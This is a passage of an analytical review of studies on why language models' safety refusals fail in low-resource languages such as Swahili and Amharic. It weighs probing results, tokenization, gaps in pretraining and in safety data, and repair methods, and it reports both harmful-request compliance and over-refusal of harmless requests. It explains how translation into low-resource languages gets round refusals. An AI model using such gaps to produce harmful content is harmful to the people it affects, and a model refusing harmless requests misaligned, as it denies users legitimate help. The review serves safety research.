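Native speakers found notable problems in 11% of the translations they checked for Zhang and colleagues. A small translation model might do much worse in Amharic, especially on requests that rely on double meanings. Translation errors could therefore account for much of the drop in Swahili. For the same to be true of Amharic, they would have to ruin nearly half of the requests, which seems less likely but is possible. To settle this, native speakers could mark which translations keep the intended contrast,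 and researchers could recalculate the AUROC for those alone.

### Splitting words into many tokens

A model may also fail to recognise a word when the tokenizer splits it into many pieces. Balani and Panda counted the tokens that each language needed per English word. Languages with higher counts tended to have larger drops, with a correlation of 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya. Once they accounted for both translation quality and token counts, the resource tier no longer had a statistically significant effect, but neither did the token counts. Nine languages are too few to separate the effects of such closely related factors.

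Qwen's tokenizer uses slightly more tokens for Hindi than for Amharic (5.3 and 5.2 per English word), but AUROC fell by 0.069 in Hindi and 0.416 in Amharic. The tokenizer that Câmara studied splits Swahili barely more than French, yet Swahili's AUROC fell about as much as that of Telugu, which had the highest token count of all. Heavy splitting may worsen the drop in some languages, but it is a poor explanation for the drop in Swahili.

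### How much of the English signal remains

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the harmful requests and also rewrote each request as someone in their community might phrase it.

For each language, the team subtracted the average activation of safe text from the average activation of harmful requests. They then calculated how much of the English difference was present in the other language:

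retained signal = (English difference · other difference) / (English difference · English difference) × 100%

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If the English difference is (3, 4) and the Hausa difference is (1, 0.5), the retained signal is (3 + 2)/(9 + 16), or 20%. A negative value means harmful requests score lower than safe text along the English direction.

At layer 16, the results for the corrected translations were:

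| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Except for Swahili in Llama, every figure is below 10%. The rewritten requests gave broadly similar results.

Oppong and colleagues suggest that figures like these are low because the models encode the concepts but don't route them to the mechanism for refusing, rather than because the models don't recognise the harm. Their main reason is that the translated and rewritten requests give almost the same difference within each language, with a cosine similarity between 0.95 and 0.996.

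This inference doesn't work, because both differences subtract the same average for safe text. Suppose each activation consisted of two numbers, the first for whether the text is a question and the second for harm. Let the safe text average (0, 0), the translated requests (10, 1) and the rewritten ones (10, −1). The two differences are then (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, even though their harm values are opposite. The high similarity comes from whatever distinguishes both sets of requests from the safe text, which need not be harm.

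The safe text came from a different collection for almost every language. For example, the safe Twi text came from a set of English–Twi translations, while the safe English text came from a set of prompts made for safety research. The differences may therefore reflect topic, length or style as much as harm.

The same flaw could make the retained signal too low. If the English and Hausa differences each mix harm with the peculiarities of a different collection, they may be nearly perpendicular even if the model represents harm identically in both languages. Using the same safe requests, translated into every language, would largely remove the problem.

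A control language would also help. Oppong and colleagues write that no suitable one exists for models of this size, because developers haven't trained them for safety in African languages. But the control doesn't have to be an African language, and German would work for Llama-3.1-8B, which refused nearly all harmful requests in German when Wang and colleagues tested it. If the retained signal for German were close to 100%, the low figures for Hausa would mean much more.

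The team also examined the models' answers for signs of understanding. They cite a reply from Mistral as a coherent Swahili answer that complies with a request to find a buyer for stolen goods. This would show that the model understood the request and still didn't refuse. But according to the note under the example, Mistral failed to understand one version of the request and had a limited understanding of the other, so the example is too doubtful to support the claim.

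### Why the results conflict

For Qwen2.5-7B in Amharic, Balani and Panda report an AUROC of 0.977 in the easy test, but Oppong and colleagues report a slightly negative retained signal, which would normally mean an AUROC of about 0.5. The choice of layer probably explains little of this difference, since they read Qwen at layers 13 and 16. Aziz and colleagues, who also found clear separation, used layer 15.

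The comparison text is a more likely cause. In the first two studies, harmful and harmless requests went through the same translation process, and the harmless ones came from the same source in every language. Anything the language or the translator adds to all requests therefore largely cancels out, but it may not in the study of African languages. Harmless texts that are easy to tell from harmful ones still make the task look simpler than it is, so neither 0.977 nor 0.5 is a good estimate of how well Qwen recognises harm in Amharic.

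A probe trained on English tests whether the model represents harm in Swahili the same way as in English, while one trained on Swahili tests whether the information is there in any form. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained separate probes for 18 languages in Qwen, Llama and Aya. They made hard negatives by replacing the harmful phrase in each request, for example turning a letter that incites violence into one that encourages peace. The AUROC was at least 0.85 in languages such as Hindi and Swahili, but close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

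Swahili is the most striking case, because Qwen answered 96% of the harmful requests in it even though the information that they were harmful was available. However, a probe trained on Swahili could simply learn the Swahili words for "violence" and "peace", which may be why the score is higher than the 0.786 that Balani and Panda obtained from an English probe. Another possible explanation is that Qwen represents harm in Swahili in a form that an English probe can't fully read. Refusals learned mainly from English examples might fail for the same reason.

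Models seem to represent harm more similarly across languages when they have more training text in those languages. Sarvam-30B is an Indian model built for English and the main Indian languages. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, compared how it represents 100 harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Around the middle of the network, the harmfulness directions for the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the English one. But the distance between the harmful and harmless averages was 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages. This resembles the invented example, in which the model represents harm in the same way but more weakly, except that here the harmless requests are hard negatives. The result is weak evidence about how a model trained on very little Amharic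 represents harm in that language.

Another behavioural check is how often models refuse harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues measured this with requests built from the same templates as harmful ones. Their Llama model wrongly refused 4.8% of the harmless requests in Dutch and 5.9% in Chinese, but 20.8% in Bengali and 25.0% in Amharic. One would expect this if the model noticed a dangerous topic in Amharic but often misjudged what the person wanted. The pattern isn't consistent, though, since the rate was 19.7% in Bulgarian and only 4.7% in Armenian, which has much less text on the web.

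### Recognising the topic but not the aim

Much of this evidence fits a model that recognises the topic of an Amharic request but not exactly what it asks for, much as a tourist might catch "letter" and "neighbour" but miss "frighten". Such a model would do well with easy negatives, since weapons and recipes are different topics, but badly with hard ones.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* provides direct evidence that models can misunderstand requests in lower-resource languages. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify the goal of 99.2% of requests in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Models can't be expected to judge whether a request is harmful when they can't identify its goal.

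However, misunderstanding doesn't explain all the failures. Leaving aside copyright requests, when these models understood a request, they gave harmful answers about as often in English (67.9%) as in the lower-resource languages (71.0%). Since they often gave harmful answers even in English, they are not a good test of why a model that refuses reliably in English stops doing so in Swahili.

The results on hard negatives also leave the failed refusals partly unexplained. The harmful requests that models answered in the study by Aziz and colleagues were blunt and came mostly from AdvBench. A model could refuse them using only the coarse signal that the easy tests detect, without being able to tell a Python process from a person. That signal was present in Swahili, yet Qwen refused only 22.9% of the harmful requests. Balani and Panda didn't measure refusals, so their results don't show that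 poor recognition causes these failures. The results do suggest that a model acting on the coarse signal would also refuse many harmless requests.

A better experiment would test understanding, harm recognition and refusal on the same requests. Native speakers would write pairs of requests in Swahili and Amharic that differ only in their aim, such as one for a threatening letter and one for a letter of complaint. The researchers would ask the model to state the aim of each request, record its harmfulness score at the last token of the request, and check whether it refuses. If the model states the aims correctly but gives both requests the same score, that would be the best evidence so far that it fails to recognise harm in a language it understands.

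## Explanations from the training data

Most languages in which refusals fail are short of both ordinary text for pretraining and examples for safety training. Researchers often name these shortages together. Lemofouet and colleagues, for instance, list uneven pretraining and missing native-language safety data among the causes of failed refusals. But the two shortages should produce different symptoms.

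### What each shortage predicts

A model trained on too little Khmer should do poorly at other tasks in Khmer and have trouble distinguishing a threatening letter from a letter of complaint. Training it on a few hundred Khmer refusals wouldn't teach it enough Khmer to make that distinction, so it would either improve little or refuse both letters.

A model trained on plenty of Khmer text but no refusals in Khmer should summarise and translate Khmer well, and should be able to tell the two letters apart. It might still write the threatening one, because it was never trained to refuse in Khmer. A small amount of training should fix this.

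| | Too little pretraining text | Too few safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks in the language | Poor | Good |
| Telling harmful requests from similar harmless ones | Poor | Good |
| Refusing harmful requests | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Effect of adding a few safety examples | Small, or the model refuses harmless requests too | Large, and the model still answers harmless requests |

Only the third row shows up in a refusal rate, which is why refusal rates alone can't separate the two explanations.

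### Mismatched generalisation

Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt described a general version of the second shortage in *Jailbroken* (2023). Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training, so a model acquires abilities in areas where it hasn't been taught to refuse. They called this mismatched generalisation. Languages are an obvious case, since companies report safety training in far fewer languages than their models support.

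If this is right, the model should comply with harmful requests most often in languages where it can give useful answers but that its safety training doesn't cover. In languages it handles very poorly, it should mostly produce nonsense. GPT-4's results in 2023 fit this pattern. It answered harmful requests more often in Zulu than in Hmong or Guarani, where many of its answers were too unclear to classify.

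Llama-3.1-8B allows a rough comparison of the two shortages, because Meta names the eight languages in which it tuned the model for safety. Thai is on the list, but Chinese, Korean and Bengali are not. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, measured the model's compliance rate on two sets of harmful requests. The tiers below use Common Crawl share:

| Language | Tier | Tuned for safety by Meta | Compliance on the two sets |
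|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | Yes | 5.6% and 9.8% |
| Chinese | High | No | 4.0% and 11.7% |
| Thai | Mid | Yes | 12.7% and 19.4% |
| Korean | Mid | No | 30.4% and 30.5% |
| Bengali | Mid | No | 65.7% and 72.9% |

Llama does about as well in Chinese as in English, so refusals learned in other languages can carry over to a language with plenty of text. The difference between Thai and Korean suggests that safety examples help too. Neither factor explains why Llama does so much worse in Bengali than in Korean, although a tier is a coarse measure that covers a tenfold range of text. The training data may also have included some Chinese refusals, even though Meta doesn't count Chinese as a supported language.

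### Where the gap appears

For *The Language Barrier*, a study from early 2024, researchers tried to find out which stage of training produces the gap. They started with the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had been through pretraining only, and trained it on safety data that they had translated into five high-resource and five low-resource languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. Every language got the same number of examples. The table shows the share of relevant answers that were harmful:

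| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource | Low-resource | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Trained to imitate safe answers | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| Then trained with a reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

The gap was small after pretraining and grew during safety training. The researchers nevertheless attribute it to pretraining. They argue that a shortage of safety examples can't explain the gap, because every language had the same number. This could happen if pretraining left the model weaker in some languages, so that it learned less from the safety examples in them.

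Results from the reward model, a second model that scores answers during training, support this. It was trained on human preferences in all the languages. In high-resource languages it picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time, but in low-resource languages it did so 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Training on a single low-resource language also did not reduce harmful answers in low-resource languages.

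Llama 2 was also barely competent in these languages. Meta's chat version gave relevant answers to 90.8% of the requests in high-resource languages but only 36.8% in low-resource ones. Such poor performance is expected when pretraining text is scarce.

The argument has some weaknesses. The small gap after pretraining doesn't show that the base model recognised harm equally well in every language, because nobody had yet trained it to refuse in any of them. The safety data were also equal only in quantity. A small translation model produced the Hausa and Igbo versions, and a model learns less from poor translations.

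The researchers tested the role of pretraining directly by repeating the safety training on a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. Its rate of harmful answers in low-resource languages was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% without the extra pretraining, and they conclude that extra text helps. But the rate in high-resource languages also fell by 2.4 points, from 57.4% to 55.0%, so the gap between low- and high-resource languages stayed at 13.2 points.

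*All Languages Matter* offers another argument that pretraining matters. It reports that LLaMA-2-Chat was less safe than Vicuna, another open model, in English but safer in other languages, and attributes this to LLaMA-2-Chat's stronger base model. But in the scores that Yong and colleagues reproduce from the study, Vicuna was safer in five of the seven other languages for which both models have a score. LLaMA-2-Chat was safer only in Japanese and Hindi, though the difference in Hindi was large (63.5% of its answers were harmless, compared with 36.8% of Vicuna's).

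### English training that reduces toxic text elsewhere

Safety training in one language can work in others without translated training data. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained several models on 24,576 pairs of English texts to prefer a polite continuation of a sentence to a toxic one. They then gave the models openings likely to lead to toxic text in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% in mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 8B. Llama's proportionally smaller drop may be due to a training method that adjusted under 2% of its parameters.

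To explain this, the team searched mGPT for neurons that promote toxic words. Using a probe trained on English comments, they identified 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons. Several of these promote words with related meanings in many languages, such as words for sex in English, Russian and German. Toxic openings in many languages activated these neurons before the training, but the neurons responded much less in every language afterwards. To test for a causal effect, the team turned down the 36 neurons in the original model, and the average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. English training apparently worked in other languages because it suppressed a mechanism that the languages share.

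The amount of pretraining text still mattered. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining. It fell more in languages where the model's activations more reliably matched a sentence with its English translation (the correlation was 0.73). So the two shortages interact, because English safety examples reduce toxicity more in languages that pretraining has connected well to English.

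None of the 17 languages was low-resource. Avoiding toxic words is also easier than refusing, because a model can do it by suppressing certain words as it writes. It has to judge the purpose of a whole request to know whether to refuse. Li and colleagues note that earlier work had found little transfer of refusals from English.

### Repairing refusals with little data

If the main problem is too few safety examples, a little training should repair refusals. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,835 requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. The answers were only in English, but they had the requests translated into nine other languages. An extra training term penalised the model when its representations of the same request pointed in different directions in different languages.

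For two languages, with representations of length 1 and a cosine similarity *c* between 0 and 1, the penalty works out as

penalty = log(1 + e^((√(1 − c) − √(1 + c)) / τ))

where τ is a constant that controls how strongly the penalty reacts to differences. Suppose τ is 1 and the English version of a request is at (1, 0). If the Swahili version is at (0, 1), *c* is 0 and the penalty is 0.69. At (0.6, 0.8) it is 0.43, and if the two versions coincide it is 0.22. Training therefore pulls the Swahili request towards the English one, and what the model learns about answering the English request should then apply to both.

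The table shows compliance rates on MultiJail. Javanese was not among the training languages.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | English | Bengali | Swahili | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 7.3% | 33.0% | 30.8% | 10.2% |
| English only | 2.9% | 17.8% | 25.1% | 4.1% |
| English answers plus the penalty | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

On a second test, the share of safe answers in Swahili rose from 6% to only 7% with English-only training, but to 93% with the penalty. These figures probably exaggerate the change. Bu and colleagues also trained Qwen with a competing method, *MPO* (2025), which uses the model's preferences in its dominant language to guide the others. Only 4% of that version's Swahili answers counted as safe on the second test, yet only 0.3% of its Swahili answers on MultiJail were unsafe. The grader for the second test was also instructed to reward answers that followed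 the user's request, so it may have marked down garbled Swahili as well as harmful Swahili.

Even so, Qwen improved greatly on MultiJail after only about 1.8 million tokens of training. That is far too little to teach a model Swahili, so the training must have built on what Qwen already knew. Such a quick improvement is what we would expect if the problem was a shortage of safety examples.

But quick repair is informative only if the model still answers harmless requests, and Bu and colleagues don't report how often it refuses these. On the second test, the share of safe answers in Kurdish rose from 12% to 97%, which would also happen if Qwen had learned to refuse almost any request in Kurdish. Qwen still answered multiple-choice exam questions in the training languages about as well as before (48.5% correct, down from 51.2%), but exam questions look nothing like harmful requests, so they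 are a very easy test of whether it refuses too much.

In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues looked for neurons that matter more for harmful requests than for ordinary ones, and found that under 0.3% of all neurons do so in both English and another language. When they disabled these shared neurons in Qwen3-8B, average compliance with harmful requests outside English rose from 18.1% to 27.6%, compared with 18.4% when they disabled random neurons. Refusals in other languages therefore depend partly on the same neurons as refusals in English.

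The team then trained only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of each model, on 802 harmful requests with refusals, translated into several languages. They also tried English examples alone, and the translated examples with random neurons. These are average compliance rates on MultiJail:

| Training | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 10.9% | 19.9% | 31.5% |
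| English examples only | 23.5% | 21.7% | 11.0% |
| Several languages, random neurons | 5.1% | 19.5% | 13.1% |
| Several languages, safety neurons | 1.6% | 8.8% | 2.2% |

English examples alone had erratic effects and more than doubled Gemma's compliance rate. Examples in several languages helped Gemma and Llama substantially even with randomly chosen neurons, so for these two models the choice of examples mattered as well as the choice of neurons.

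The training examples didn't have to include every language. When the researchers left out Bengali, Llama's compliance rate in Bengali still fell from about 70% to about 14%. Thai and Korean examples could not have caused this drop if Llama had no way of recognising harm in Bengali, unless it had learned to refuse nearly everything. The researchers give examples of harmless requests that the model still answers, but don't report how often it refuses such requests.

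Two other studies got different results on how well English-only safety training works in other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that it was not enough to make models safe in their 12 European languages, even for the same categories of harm. Most European languages have much more text than Swahili, so a shortage of pretraining text is a less likely explanation for this failure. *One Anchor for All* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, had more success applying English-only training to shared safety neurons. Averaged over six languages, compliance in a Qwen model fell from 27.7% to 8.1% in one setting and from 18.4% to 5.9% in another.

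Neuwinger and colleagues ran the most informative training test, because they measured refusals of closely matched harmless requests too. They trained models on refusals and on helpful answers to harmless requests in 44 languages, then tested them in 60:

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Matched harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3%, then 1.4% | 10.3%, then 6.3% |
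| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9%, then 2.0% | 4.5%, then 5.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5%, then 2.9% | 2.7%, then 19.8% |

Apertus and Llama learned to refuse harmful requests without refusing many more harmless ones, and they improved by similar amounts in languages inside and outside the training set. This fits well with the explanation that the models had seen too few safety examples. Much of Olmo's improvement, however, came from refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

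These are averages over 60 languages, which could hide a failure in the few languages with the least text. The same automated process wrote the harmless requests for both training and testing, so the models may have learned patterns specific to that process. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so some of the refusals in the last column were probably correct.

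### When refusals made models less safe

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* that training models on additional refusals made them less safe, which would be surprising if the only problem were a shortage of refusals in the training data. They gave about 28,000 safety-related prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, an OpenAI model that complied with only 3.1% of harmful requests on MultiJail, and trained three smaller models to imitate its answers.

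On MultiJail, compliance rose from 5.0% to 21.6% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% in Qwen3-8B. In Llama-3-8B it went from 12.5% to 13.9%, a change that could not be distinguished from chance over repeated runs. Gemma's compliance rose by 14 percentage points in high-resource languages and 18 in low-resource ones, so the training seems to have damaged refusal in general rather than in particular languages.

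The team suspects that the content of the answers caused the damage. A grader classed 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without becoming harmful. A small model that imitates these may learn to discuss dangerous subjects without learning where to stop. Removing the boundary answers reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. The models may also have copied o1-mini's occasional mistakes, or forgotten some of their earlier training. Their scores on a mathematics test fell by 5 to 8 percentage points, which is consistent with forgetting.

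Neuwinger and colleagues also used answers written by another model, but they checked the answers and mixed in harmless requests and ordinary instructions. Their success suggests that training on refusals in several languages can help if the model also learns what not to refuse. The number of safety examples in each language is therefore a poor guide to what a model has learned from them.

### Hard cases

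If models failed because they had too little pretraining text or too few safety examples in a language, we would not expect them to fail most in English, which has the most of both. Yet Grok fails most in English, and so does Llama-3.3-70B in tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, where it answered 13.0% of harmful requests in English and 5.3% after translation.

A shortage of text can explain part of this. A model that is poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones will make more mistakes, but these can be either complying with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. If it tends to refuse when unsure, it will look safer in Bengali than in English but also refuse more harmless requests. Llama-3.3-70B does wrongly refuse harmless requests much more often in Bengali than in Dutch. But this doesn't explain why a model would comply with 13% of harmful requests in its strongest language.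 That must have another cause, perhaps how its developers balanced helpfulness against safety.

The effect of model size is another difficulty. Larger models usually know more languages better, so English safety training should carry over to more of them. Bu and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen2.5. English-only training raised the average share of safe answers across ten languages by 16 percentage points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 10 in the 3-billion model and 7 in the 7-billion model. They suggest that small models have to share more components between languages, while large ones have room for separate components. These figures are only weak evidence because they come from the test that may have penalised garbled answers. Mismatched generalisation would also predict this trend if, as models get larger, their abilities in other languages grow faster than the effect of safety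 training spreads to those languages.

Models also differ widely in the same language. Before any extra training, Gemma-2-9B answered 7.0% of the MultiJail requests in Swahili, while Qwen2.5-7B answered 30.8%. Google may have used more Swahili text, more Swahili refusals, or both. Neither Google nor Alibaba publishes its full training data, so one can attribute almost any result to the data after the fact. Testing this explanation would require training small models from scratch and independently varying the amount of Swahili text and the number of Swahili refusals.

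### Missing data as the cause of a missing concept

A shortage of pretraining text could explain why a model has no concept of some kind of harm, just as someone who has never heard of phishing has no concept of it. That explanation is compatible with the view that models lack understanding, although people sometimes offer uneven training data as an alternative to it. Only a shortage of safety examples is a real alternative, because it implies that the model recognises the harm but hasn't learned to act on it.

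Several experiments could distinguish a concept that is absent for want of data from one that is present but not connected to refusal:

| Experiment | Concept absent | Concept present, refusal untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in Swahili why a request is harmful | The model can summarise the request but can't say what is wrong with it | The model gives the right reason |
| Add ordinary Swahili text but no refusals | Recognition of harm improves | Little changes |
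| Add Swahili refusals for one kind of harm | The model refuses only that kind, or harmless requests too | The model refuses other kinds and still answers harmless requests |
| Add refusals only in other languages | Little changes in Swahili | Refusals in Swahili improve |

There is already some evidence on the last row. Leaving Bengali out of the training made little difference for Llama-3.1-8B, and the models that Neuwinger and colleagues trained improved in languages in which they had been trained on no refusals. Both results support the view that the concept is present, as does Aziz and colleagues' finding that one or two examples of each kind are often enough to reset a threshold for detecting harm in a low-resource language.

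Equal amounts of safety training barely helped Llama 2 in Hausa and Igbo, which seems to fit the other column better. But most of its answers in low-resource languages were irrelevant, so the problem was probably its poor ability in those languages.

Models are most likely to lack a concept entirely when it concerns a local harm. A model can produce fluent Hausa without having learned about a small extremist movement in northern Nigeria, and training it on English refusals won't teach it what the movement's name means. Neuwinger and colleagues compared requests that differed only in whether they used a generic term or a local name. Models failed about equally often on both versions, but of the harmful tasks a model failed in at least one version, it failed fewer than half in both. Missing local knowledge could explain some of the failures that occurred only with local names, and asking the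 model what each name refers to would show how many.
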